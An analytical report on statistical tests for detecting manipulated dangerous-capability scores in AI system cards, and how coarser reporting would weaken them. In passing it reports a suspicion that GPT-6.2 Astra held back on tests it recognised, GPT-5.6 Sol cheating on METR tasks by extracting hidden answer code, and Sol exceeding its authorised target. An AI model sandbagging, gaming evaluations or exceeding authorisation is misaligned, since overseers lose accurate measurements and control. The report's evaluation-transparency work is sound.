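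The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the tests that OpenAI used to judge each level from "additional informational assessments". This should help readers see which results counted towards a verdict. Turner describes some of the new exploratory tests, including one in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished biology experiments. Even an exact score on so few experiments would give a very uncertain estimate of the model's ability.

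Developers also publish more assessments by outsiders, who don't always support the company's own conclusion. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. OpenAI said Astra had met the Critical threshold, to which attacks on hardened systems are central, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's card includes both this result and the successful attacks that its own experts supervised, so readers can see a disagreement that the verdict alone would have hidden.

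Test results for GPT-6.2 Astra also conflicted. According to thezvi, its scores on OpenAI's High-level biology tests fell slightly, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. That is a guess, but if he is right, OpenAI's scores may be a poor measure of what the model can do.

When outsiders publish their own reports, the developer does not have sole control over how much detail is published. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) appeared in December, about two weeks after the model's release, and links to a technical report with all its benchmark results. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, less than three weeks later. It found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump. It also found that an early version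 of the model, with some safeguards off, rarely refused to help evade the checks meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request.

Independent access of this kind is growing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would carry out assessments in a secure environment on the company's premises. The assessments will cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they may add little to the published scores on dangerous capabilities. The arrangement's rules on when the assessors may publish could determine how much detail reaches the public.

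The gaps in these cards are probably not responses to a forensic test. The audit of AI leaderboards came too late to affect the 2025 cards. It appeared in the same month as the Astra card and covered only public leaderboards, so it gave developers little reason to change how they report dangerous capabilities. A developer might still write vaguely because it expects such tests in future. OpenAI's biology results show no sign of this, since they now include the scores and thresholds that a bunching test would use.

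## What would bands, verdicts or fewer evaluations do to a forensic test of AI results?

A developer worried about a forensic test could publish bands or verdicts instead of exact scores, or publish fewer results. How much this weakens the test depends on the type of test, because a bunching test, a check for impossible percentages and a check of last digits each use different detail. Some bands don't weaken a bunching test at all. Dropping four well-chosen results can weaken it almost as much as dropping a hundred at random.

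### Counting results on each side of a threshold

Gerber and Malhotra (2008), in *Publication Bias in Two Leading Political Science Journals*, introduced a bunching test called the "caliper" test to check whether the usual cutoff for statistical significance was distorting what journals published. The test compares the number of results just above and just below the cutoff. Within a narrow window, the two counts should be about equal if nobody has manipulated or selected the results.

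Suppose researchers pool the results from many system cards and find 24 scores within five percentage points of their thresholds. Eighteen are just below, where developers want them, and six are at the threshold or just above. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, the probability of 18 or more falling below would be about 0.011 (190,051 of the 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible arrangements).

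Real tests have produced similar ratios. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined 45 political science studies and found about three times as many results just above the cutoff for significance as just below it. Such an imbalance would occur by chance between 3% and 7% of the time, depending on the width of the window around the cutoff.

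It may be hard to find 24 close results for AI, though. None of the four High-level biology scores in OpenAI's Astra card is within five points of its threshold. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) found only three results within its standard window. Even if all three had been on the favourable side, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in eight.

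### Where the bands begin

If developers switch to five-point bands that start at the threshold, the bunching test gives the same result. With a threshold of 50%, the 18 results appear as "45 to 50%" and the 6 as "50 to 55%", so the probability is still 0.011. The only loss is that the tester can no longer use a narrower window.

Wider bands weaken the test even if they start at the threshold. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, explain why in their work on company earnings. Managers can move earnings only so far, and an interval much wider than that takes in many results that nobody moved. For the AI example, suppose honest testing would have put 12 results in every five-point band, and developers nudged six from just above the threshold to just below. The same six results become harder to notice as the bands widen:

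| Width of each band | Results below and above | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 18 and 6 | 0.011 |
| 10 points | 30 and 18 | 0.06 |
| 20 points | 54 and 42 | 0.13 |

A reader can't run the test on a band that straddles the threshold. "45 to 55%" covers all 24 results without showing how many fall on each side. But if the developer also states whether each model reached the threshold, the reader can combine the two and recover the split of 18 and 6.

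A verdict without a band hides how many results were close. Suppose the cards contain 200 results, of which 140 are below their thresholds. The 18 near misses are among the 140, but a reader can't pick them out. The split of 140 to 60 isn't suspicious, because most models may be far from dangerous.

Rounding to whole percentages harms this test less, but it can put a result on the wrong side of the threshold. A model that answers 124 of 250 questions correctly scores 49.6%, which a developer would round to 50%. A wider window can compensate for some of these inaccuracies, as *Are most published research findings false?* notes.

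Rounding can also create a false alarm. *Detecting p-hacking* (2019) tested research results from several fields for a jump at the significance cutoff. In engineering and medicine, the jump was highly significant in the rounded figures but no longer significant after the researchers corrected for rounding.

### Why the two sides may not be equally likely

According to *Examining publication bias* (Schneck, 2017), the caliper test assumes that results in a window around a threshold are equally likely to fall on either side. Honest results may not meet this assumption. If developers set their thresholds a little beyond what most current models can do, scores will become rarer as they rise towards and past the threshold, and perhaps 60% of honest results in the window would fall below it. The probability of 18 or more out of 24 honest results falling below would then be about 0.096, so such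 a count would be weak evidence of manipulation.

A narrower window reduces this problem. If scores thin out at a steady rate, a 60% share in a window of five points on each side becomes 52% in a window of one point on each side. But only about five of the 24 results would remain, and with five results, at least four fall on the suspicious side by chance 19% of the time.

Schneck ran into both difficulties when he simulated the test on research findings. His two widest windows distorted the rate of false alarms. With narrower windows, the test had decent power only with 1,000 studies. It needs so many because most results are far from the threshold, and manipulation may shift only a few of the close ones. If manipulation raised the share of close results on the favourable side from 50% to 60%, a tester would need about 150 close results for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance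 level.

A different method needs a weaker assumption: honest results can be more common on one side of the cutoff, as long as there is no sudden jump. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* (Jerke, Velicu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common results are as they approach the cutoff from each side, then checks whether the two estimates match there. This suits AI thresholds better, but it takes a lot of data. The study used 12,340 test statistics from 571 papers. A tester could still do a rough version with bands that start at the threshold, by following the counts from "35 to 40%" to "40 to 45%" and so on, but not with verdicts.

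Both methods are also less reliable when results are not independent. Suppose the 24 results came from 12 models that each took two very similar tests, and each model fell on the same side both times. The evidence would then be 9 models against 3, not 18 results against 6, and the probability would be 0.073.

### Fewer evaluations

If developers publish only half of their results and the close ones keep the same proportions, at 9 and 3, the probability rises to the same 0.073, and the evidence no longer meets the 5% standard. More generally, if manipulation puts three-quarters of close results on the favourable side, the test would detect it 77% of the time with 24 close results but only 39% of the time with 12.

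Random omissions are an inefficient way to escape the test, because most omitted results are far from any threshold. To lose 12 of the 24 close results, developers would have to drop about 100 of their 200 results. Someone who knew which results mattered could drop far fewer:

| Results dropped, out of 200 | Close results left | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 and 6 | 0.011 |
| 100 at random | About 9 and 3 | 0.073 |
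| 4 just below the threshold | 14 and 6 | 0.058 |
| 12 just below the threshold | 6 and 6 | 0.61 |

These are odd results to drop, because the model "passed" each of these tests. A developer worried about its image would rather drop the six results at or just above the threshold. That would leave 18 results below the threshold and none at or just above it, a split with a probability of about one in 262,000. Dropping bad results therefore makes the bunching more obvious, and a developer has to drop some good results to hide it.

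A tester who finds 18 and 0 still can't tell what caused the split. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2022) make this point about research papers in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*. A jump at the cutoff can appear because researchers adjusted their analyses or because journals rejected the results on the other side, and the published figures generally aren't enough to distinguish the two causes.

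Elliott and colleagues also show that some kinds of selection leave no jump. Imagine a developer that can test a model with two different sets of tools, each of which is equally likely to give any score from 40% to 60%. The threshold is 50%. The developer could follow either of these habits:

- **Stop when the score is low enough.** It publishes the first score if that is below 50%. Otherwise it tries the second set of tools and publishes the lower score.
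- **Always take the lower score.** It uses both sets of tools every time and publishes the lower of the two results.

Either way, three-quarters of the published scores fall below the threshold, when half should. The first habit makes scores just below 50% one and a half times as common as scores just above it, and a large enough sample would reveal that jump. The second makes low scores more common across the whole range, without creating a jump. A developer could follow the second habit without thinking about the threshold.

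In medical trials, researchers sometimes measure several outcomes and then present whichever came out best as the main one. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) simulated this switching and found that two standard tests, one that looks for a jump at the cutoff and one that compares counts near it, almost never detected it. A newer method that uses the whole distribution had detection rates above 70%, but with data on 17,680 outcomes from 5,310 trials. System cards contain far fewer dangerous capability results, and the method would also need exact figures.

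### Percentages that cannot occur

A consistency test checks whether a published figure is arithmetically possible, and it needs only one result. On an evaluation with 200 right-or-wrong questions, every score is a multiple of 0.5%. A card that reports 47.3% must contain a mistake, because 94 correct answers make 47.0% and 95 make 47.5%.

Only 201 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible on this test, so the check would catch a figure invented at random about 80% of the time. If results are rounded to whole percentages, all 101 figures are possible, so the check can't catch any invented figure.

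Brown and Heathers devised this check for psychology and described it in *The GRIM Test* (2017). They could apply it to only 71 of the 260 articles they examined, but about half of those 71 contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, all of which confirmed an error. Many such errors have innocent causes, such as a typing mistake or a participant skipping a question.

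Averaging weakens the test, because each extra run adds more possible scores. With two runs of the 200 questions, scores can rise in steps of 0.25 points, and the share of invented figures that the check catches falls from 80% to 60%. With five runs, the steps are 0.1 points and every figure with one decimal place is possible. A second decimal place restores most of the power:

| Test | Whole percentages | One decimal place | Two decimal places |
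|---|---|---|---|
| 41 questions, one run | 58% caught | 96% caught | Over 99% caught |
| 200 questions, one run | None caught | 80% caught | 98% caught |
| 200 questions, average of five runs | None caught | None caught | 90% caught |

A tester also needs to know the number of runs, because without it an average like the Astra card's 41.36% may look like a mistake. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which concerns fabricated tables in scientific papers, describes checks of this kind as powerful when their assumptions hold. A tester can't verify those assumptions if the developer leaves out the number of runs or gives partial credit without explaining the rules.

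Rounding can weaken a test less when it checks several linked figures together than when it checks only one. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents such a test for systems that sort items into two groups. It treats each rounded score as a range, then checks whether any set of right and wrong answers could produce all the published scores. Suppose a developer tries a safety filter on 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and reports that the filter blocks 90% of the dangerous requests and lets through 80% of the harmless ones. Overall accuracy must then be about 85%, so a published accuracy of 87% would be wrong, even though each figure is possible alone.

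If this test finds an inconsistency, either the scores or the tester's description of the experiment must be wrong. Fazekas and Kovács applied an earlier version to more than 100 papers about finding blood vessels in images of the retina, and found that most of them ranked methods using figures that weren't comparable. Averaging limits the current test too, since it handles 20 kinds of score from a single set of results but only four when researchers have averaged them across several sets.

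For dangerous capability results, the bigger limitation is that a consistency check catches only figures that no honest run could produce. If a tester stops trying to raise the score at 49%, the 49% is a real result and passes. An invented 47.5% on the 200-question test also passes, and anyone who knows about the check can choose a figure like that.

### Digits that carry no meaning

A last-digit test checks for invented measurements by counting how often each final digit appears. It works when measurements are so fine that the last digit is practically random. If a worker uses about 45 grams of hand sanitiser in a day and the scale measures hundredths of a gram, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the last place about equally often. The rounding test for company earnings relies on much the same property in tenths of a cent.

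*In Press at Psychological Science* (Yu, Leif and Uri, 2018) applied the test to a study of sanitiser use in Chinese factories. In one experiment, amounts like 45.56 grams were about three times as common as amounts like 45.53. Yu and colleagues checked other data sets measured in grams, including soup consumption and the size of bullfrogs, and found the even spread they expected. They didn't claim to know who was responsible for the unusual digits. *Number-Bunching* (Simonsohn, 2019) found that entire values also repeated too often in the same data, and two of the sanitiser study's authors then asked for its retraction.

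Most AI scores are unsuitable for this test because they come from counting correct answers. A percentage score on 200 questions, reported to one decimal place, always ends in 0 or 5, even if the developer is honest. Simonsohn makes a similar point about his own method, which in its basic form needs measurements that are more precise than anyone requires, and counts don't have that extra precision.

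The test might examine the number of seconds a model takes for each attempt at a task. If the developer rounds 4,817 seconds to 80 minutes, the random final digit is lost. The remaining digits depend on how hard the task was, so an uneven spread would be normal.

It would also take many measurements. If someone inventing figures used 3 and 7 each twice as often as any other digit, a standard test would need about 140 figures for an 80% chance of detecting it. System cards usually give averages rather than individual attempts, so rounding would remove little evidence that such a test could use.

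### What outsiders can still check

If a developer publishes only verdicts, outsiders with access to the same model can still compare those verdicts with their own. Suppose outside testers repeat 40 evaluations and agree with the developer on 30. In each of the other ten, one side found that the model had reached the threshold and the other found that it hadn't. If only chance separates the two sides, the disagreements should split about evenly. If the outsiders were the ones who found the threshold reached in nine of the ten, the probability of getting at least nine by chance would be 11 in 1,024, or about 0.011. That evidence would be as strong as the original bunching result, and it wouldn't require exact figures from the developer.

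*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that outsiders often get substantially lower scores than developers on ordinary benchmarks. Developers want high scores there, so they may be flattering their models, but they may also just be better at prompting them. On a dangerous capability test, outsiders would get higher scores than the developer if the developer hadn't tried hard. Such a result would be difficult to blame on the outsiders' lack of skill, which would lower their scores.

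Both sides must test the same version with similar safeguards, because a gap between the results of two different versions doesn't show whether the developer reported either one fairly. According to the same work, Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released.

Comparisons between sources are also rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% limit in 94 of 181 cases. That limit doesn't account for chance, and the organisations may have used different settings, so one disagreement is weak evidence against a developer. *The novelty exposed*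 (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports for publicly downloadable models included any outside evaluation.

Scores from outsiders can help detect evaluations that a developer left out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once from benchmarks that none of them had. If developers were choosing flattering benchmarks or training for them, the first estimate should be higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is weak reassurance about dangerous capabilities, because developers have an incentive to make their models look less able on those tests. The same comparison could work there too if outsiders ran the missing tests.

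A forensic test could also count reversed verdicts. Suppose one developer later has to change 8 of 40 verdicts from "not reached" to "reached", and another changes 2 of 40. If both were equally prone to error, the first would have at least 8 of the 10 reversals only about 4% of the time. It is better to compare developers than to expect reversals in both directions, because further testing can uncover an ability but rarely proves that a model lacks one. The count would grow slowly, because 40 verdicts at three fields per model require at least 14 models, and only re-examined verdicts can be reversed.

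The table shows each change applied to the same example, which has 24 close results among 200 and a consistency test on 200 questions in a single run.

| What developers publish | Bunching test | Consistency test | Last-digit test | Comparison with outsiders' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decimal place | Works (0.011) | Catches 80% | Unsuitable for counted scores | Works |
| Whole percentages | Works, with a few results on the wrong side | Catches none | Fails | Works, with the same few errors |
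| Five-point bands starting at the threshold | Works (0.011) | Catches none | Fails | Works |
| Bands across the threshold | Fails | Catches none | Fails | Works only for large gaps |
| Verdicts only | Fails | Catches none | Fails | Works |
| Half the results, chosen at random | Weaker (0.073) | Catches 80% of invented figures still published | Unsuitable for counted scores | Works on the remaining results |
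| All but four near misses | Weaker (0.058) | Catches 80% of invented figures still published | Unsuitable for counted scores | Works on the remaining results |

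## How could outsiders tell evasion from honest reasons for less detail?

A developer may replace exact scores in its system cards with bands, bounds or verdicts to evade a forensic test, but a developer that tests its models honestly can also have good reasons to do so. Each honest reason would lead a developer to remove a different kind of detail, so outsiders can check whether the missing detail fits the stated reason.

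### Honest reasons to be less exact

Sometimes a test is too easy for the model. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put the time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

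METR has no model of its own to protect, so evasion is an unlikely explanation for these wide ranges. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a paper by outside testers, also reports a range. It estimates that Astra can do tasks of up to somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour without writing out its reasoning. The estimate is a range because Astra scored close to the maximum on the tests.

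A test that is too easy can support a lower limit, such as "at least 16 hours", but not an upper limit, such as "below threshold". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had reached their ceiling, while Anthropic still rated the risk "low", though with noticeably less conviction. The ceiling explains why Anthropic had no useful score to give, but the "low" rating has to rest on other evidence.

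A single figure can also mislead. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
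| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Its standard method gives 11.3 hours, but another scoring rule gives a result more than 20 times as high. Publishing only the 11.3-hour figure would have looked precise and hidden that difference, so METR published all three figures. A developer could cite the same problem to justify publishing only a verdict, but that would give readers less information than METR did.

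Small samples are a good reason to drop decimals. If a model passes 7 of 10 trials, a 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 40% to 89%, so "70.0%" suggests far too much precision. A small sample doesn't justify leaving out the count, though, because "7 of 10" is exact. Sometimes it is better to drop a weak measurement altogether. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it divided up its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to explain another survey, and added that leaving such surveys out of future system cards would be reasonable if Anthropic didn't think they revealed much.

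Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. A breakdown of biology scores by task could show an attacker which steps a model can handle and which still need an expert. Details of a successful cyberattack could help others repeat it before anyone fixes the flaw. An overall score is much less useful to an attacker, and there appears to be no documented case of a developer withholding a biology or cyber score because the score was dangerous. OpenAI published exact scores for all eight of Astra's biology tests, which suggests that it doesn't consider such scores too dangerous.

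Anthropic cited commercial secrecy when it redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

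Developers may also run out of time. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. In theory this takes about a day, but a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and people have to check for cheating. METR's results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in it, so an estimate missing at release may appear later.

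The table sets out what outsiders should expect under each explanation:

| Explanation | Detail that should disappear | When | Results affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test too easy | Exact scores and upper limits | Until a harder test is ready | Scores near the test's maximum |
| Single figure misleads | The headline number, but not the alternatives | Whenever scoring rules matter a lot | Tests with much cheating or many refusals |
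| Small sample | Decimals, but not counts | Every time the developer uses the test | All results on that test, good or bad |
| Help for attackers | Questions, methods and breakdowns by task | Until someone fixes the flaw, or indefinitely in biology | More of them as models become more capable |
| Commercial secrecy | Training methods and causes of progress | While rivals don't know them | Mostly internal research and unreleased models |
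| Short schedule | Repeat runs and outside tests | At release, with more detail later | Slow tests, whatever the result |
| Evasion | Whatever a tester or critic would use | Once scrutiny seems likely | Results near a threshold or on its wrong side |

### Vagueness near a threshold

It would be suspicious if a developer gave exact scores when they were low but, when they were close to a danger threshold, said only which side they fell on. Security concerns could produce a similar pattern, because a model near the threshold is more dangerous than one far below it. Scores well above the threshold should help distinguish the two motives. If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 80%, a developer worried about attackers has even more reason to be vague, while one that wants to hide close calls has less, because the model has clearly crossed the threshold.

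Honest uncertainty also matters most near a threshold, but a developer worried about it can publish the score with its margin of error. A developer that reports only "below threshold" omits both the score and the uncertainty.

Outsiders can't see which of the missing scores were close, but they could use scores from outside testers or figures the developer publishes later, provided these come from the same version of the model.

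A case from Anthropic nearly fits this comparison, although it involves an estimated speedup, not a test score. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a less certain picture. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

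A factor of two may matter for Anthropic's commitments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the August wording well. Rivals can't learn from a speedup figure how to achieve the speedup, and in November Anthropic let METR publish an estimate that benchmark scores for its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. (That estimate measures progress from all causes, while the August figure concerned the help that AI gave.) On the other hand, the public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern.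 A company trying to hide the speedup would be unlikely to do either. The wording left out a material doubt, but the motive for omitting it is unclear.

Even a clear pattern should change a reader's mind only gradually. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer coarsens strategically. Suppose also that strategic developers replace a close score with a verdict 80% of the time, and honest ones 30% of the time. One such replacement should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 40%, and three independent ones should raise it to about 83%. But if one company-wide policy produced all three, they count as little more than one.

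### Full figures in confidence

A developer with a real security or secrecy concern can still show the full figures to a regulator or outside assessor. If it refuses to show them to anyone, security and secrecy become weaker excuses. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version of the February Risk Report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

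The assessor can then judge whether the omissions are fair. In March 2026 METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions to a report on Claude Opus 4.6 by their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and how much the redacted information mattered. In October 2025 METR (2025) found that the redactions to an earlier Anthropic report were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had left out of its report on GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

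In its less reassuring November assessment, METR compared the private and public versions of the August Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. This comparison is more useful than a count of redactions because it shows which way the missing detail would have moved a reader's judgement.

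Confidential access can't rule out every strategic motive. A developer might share a figure with METR confidentially but omit it from the public report to avoid criticism, which would count as strategic coarsening. The developer may also have some control over what the assessor publishes. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information, although OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. thezvi reports that Anthropic also withheld a few items from METR as too sensitive.

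### Exact good news and vague bad news

Outsiders can also check whether a developer is exact about flattering results and vague about embarrassing ones, a pattern one study found in company forecasts. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether Astra also ran without safeguards, which would affect the comparison. Readers also need the number of attempts, because if there were only 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

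One flattering figure doesn't establish a pattern, and OpenAI also gave exact biology scores on tests where Astra passed the threshold for danger. A fair comparison would look at good and bad results in the same part of the same kind of document, because a launch post is an advertisement and the opening of a system card is a summary. For example, the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives one verdict in each field for three models, although Sol is the flagship and the other two are cheaper.

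It can be hard to tell which results are bad for the developer, because results that show a model is dangerous can also be good publicity. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement on social media when Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of METR's range. Results on misbehaviour suit this comparison better, because hardly any customer wants a model that attacks targets without permission.

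### Before and after a test

If researchers announced a forensic test of some developers' results, outsiders could check whether those developers then cut more detail than the others. But the next system card covers a more capable model, and developers may have honest reasons to report less about it, such as scores near the maximum on old tests or a need for stricter security. The comparison therefore helps only if both groups' models changed in similar ways.

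A bunching test can cover only developers whose reports are detailed enough for it, and those developers have the most detail to lose. Their reports might become less detailed for ordinary reasons, while developers whose reports were already vague have little left to cut. A larger loss of detail among tested developers is therefore not enough to show evasion.

There are also very few developers, which makes chance harder to rule out. Suppose researchers test three of six developers, and those three then make the three largest cuts in detail. If the test had no effect, this would happen by chance one time in 20. With two tested developers out of four, the equivalent result would happen one time in six. More system cards from the same companies would help less than the same number of cards from different companies, because one policy can shape all of a company's cards.

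Outside assessments are just as concentrated. From October 2025 to early November 2026, METR listed ten reviews of particular developers' models, reports or monitoring systems, of which seven concerned Anthropic and three OpenAI. These numbers are enough for careful case studies but too small for a reliable statistical comparison of motives.

### What vagueness costs a developer

Developers lose some trust when they hold back detail. METR acknowledged that, because of the redactions in its November assessment, the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version, so holding back detail may lead to the scrutiny that a developer wants to avoid.

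Vague reporting also stands out when rivals are more exact. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real research than popular forecasts imply. He complained that Anthropic hadn't released data of the same detail and quality. But he had little or no Anthropic data to use, so his evidence that AI fell short of the forecasts was about models from OpenAI and Google, which had been more open.

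Reporting less detail weakens a developer's marketing when the results concern autonomous work or hacking, because strong results there can attract customers. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment, and some investors may like to hear that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A high score on a test of help with biological weapons attracts few customers, so a developer loses few sales by publishing only a verdict.

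OpenAI's Astra card gives its most exact results for biology. If marketing were the main influence on detail, developers would be least exact there and most exact about cyber and AI research. The card's greater detail on biology may simply have a technical cause, since an exam is easier to score than an attack on a browser. But the card shows that a developer can publish exact results on dangerous capabilities even where an impressive score brings it little benefit.

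That leaves the risk of losing trust as the main deterrent to being vague about biology. The unravelling argument implies that readers should think worse of a developer that stays vague while its rivals publish exact scores. But if several developers switch from scores to verdicts together, none stands out. Many customers will also choose a model for its price and usefulness without reading the biology results. The risk of losing trust is therefore likely to influence a developer only if regulators, researchers or large customers notice the missing figures and treat the developer differently as a result.

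## Which reporting formats would stop detail from being dropped?

If the risk of losing trust isn't enough to keep detail in a report, a regulator can mandate a format that fixes which figures an organisation must report and in what units, precision and layout. Regulators have imposed such formats on banks and factories, and two accounting professors have proposed one for earnings per share. These cases suggest that a format can block several kinds of coarsening and make other gaps easy to see if someone enforces it, though it can't make a developer test its model thoroughly.

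### A third decimal place for earnings

In their Accounting Today column, Miller and Bahnson urged US regulators to require three decimal places for any earnings per share below one dollar. In their example, a company earns 1.49 cents a share. If it nudges that figure to 1.50, it can report two cents instead of one, doubling its published earnings. With a third decimal place, it would report 1.5 cents either way.

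The example makes the proposal look slightly better than it is. A company that earns 1.44 cents would still gain by reaching 1.45, because its published figure would rise from 1.4 to 1.5 cents, though that is an increase of only 7%. The proposal creates ten times as many rounding points, but crossing each one raises the published figure by only a tenth as much.

The proposal does less to deter companies from adjusting earnings to meet a forecast. Suppose analysts expect 14 cents a share and the company has 100 million shares. When companies report whole cents, 13.5 cents is enough, so a company at 13.4 needs another $100,000 of income. With a third decimal place (tenths of a cent), it would need 13.95 cents, or another $550,000, and would probably give up. But a company at 13.9 cents, which already met the forecast under the old rule, would now need another $50,000 and might be tempted to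 find it. For these companies, the proposal only moves the rounding point. The old rounding point might also still matter if analysts and databases kept rounding to whole cents, as the IBES database does.

The extra digit would preserve detail more reliably than it would prevent nudging. A company could no longer hide the tenths of a cent by switching its accounts from thousands of dollars to millions, because it would have to print that digit.

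Miller and Bahnson claimed that the change would cost nothing to implement. They admitted the irony of asking for more digits when managers have so much discretion over items such as depreciation and bad debts that even whole cents overstate the precision of earnings. But they wanted the extra digit to curb misbehaviour, not to measure earnings better. US rules still called for whole cents in 2021, so there is no evidence of how the proposal would work in practice.

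A format also has to specify the rounding rule. In the 1980s the Vancouver Stock Exchange calculated an index to three decimal places, but its computer dropped the remaining digits instead of rounding. National Law Review's *Why round when truncating so much easier* recounts that this soon pulled the index down from 1,000 to the low 500s. The computer recalculated the index about 2,800 times a day and lost about 0.0005 points each time on average, or 1.4 points a day. If companies cut their earnings to whole cents by dropping digits, they would have a reason to nudge 13.9 cents up to 14.0 instead of 13.4 up to 13.5.

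Many academic journals ask for exact p-values, which should end the habit of writing "significant at the 5 percent level" for results just under 0.05. The number of decimals also matters, because "p = 0.05" could be rounded from anything between 0.045 and 0.055, on either side of the cutoff. It is unclear how much these rules have changed what researchers publish. An exact p-value also doesn't show how many analyses the researchers tried before they chose one.

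### Gaps that readers can see

Banks are a closer parallel to AI developers, because many use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Pillar 3 is the part of the international banking rules that makes banks publish figures on their risks and capital. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Basel Committee, which writes these rules, concluded that investors couldn't compare banks well enough from what they published. Its *Revised Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2015) therefore introduced standard templates. The templates for the figures that matter most to a bank's capital requirements have a fixed layout. Banks can use their own layout for the others, but must give a similar level of detail.

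In a fixed template, a bank may delete a row that doesn't apply to it, but it may not renumber the rows that follow. If a report jumps from row 6 to row 8, readers can see that a figure is missing and look up what row 7 should have contained.

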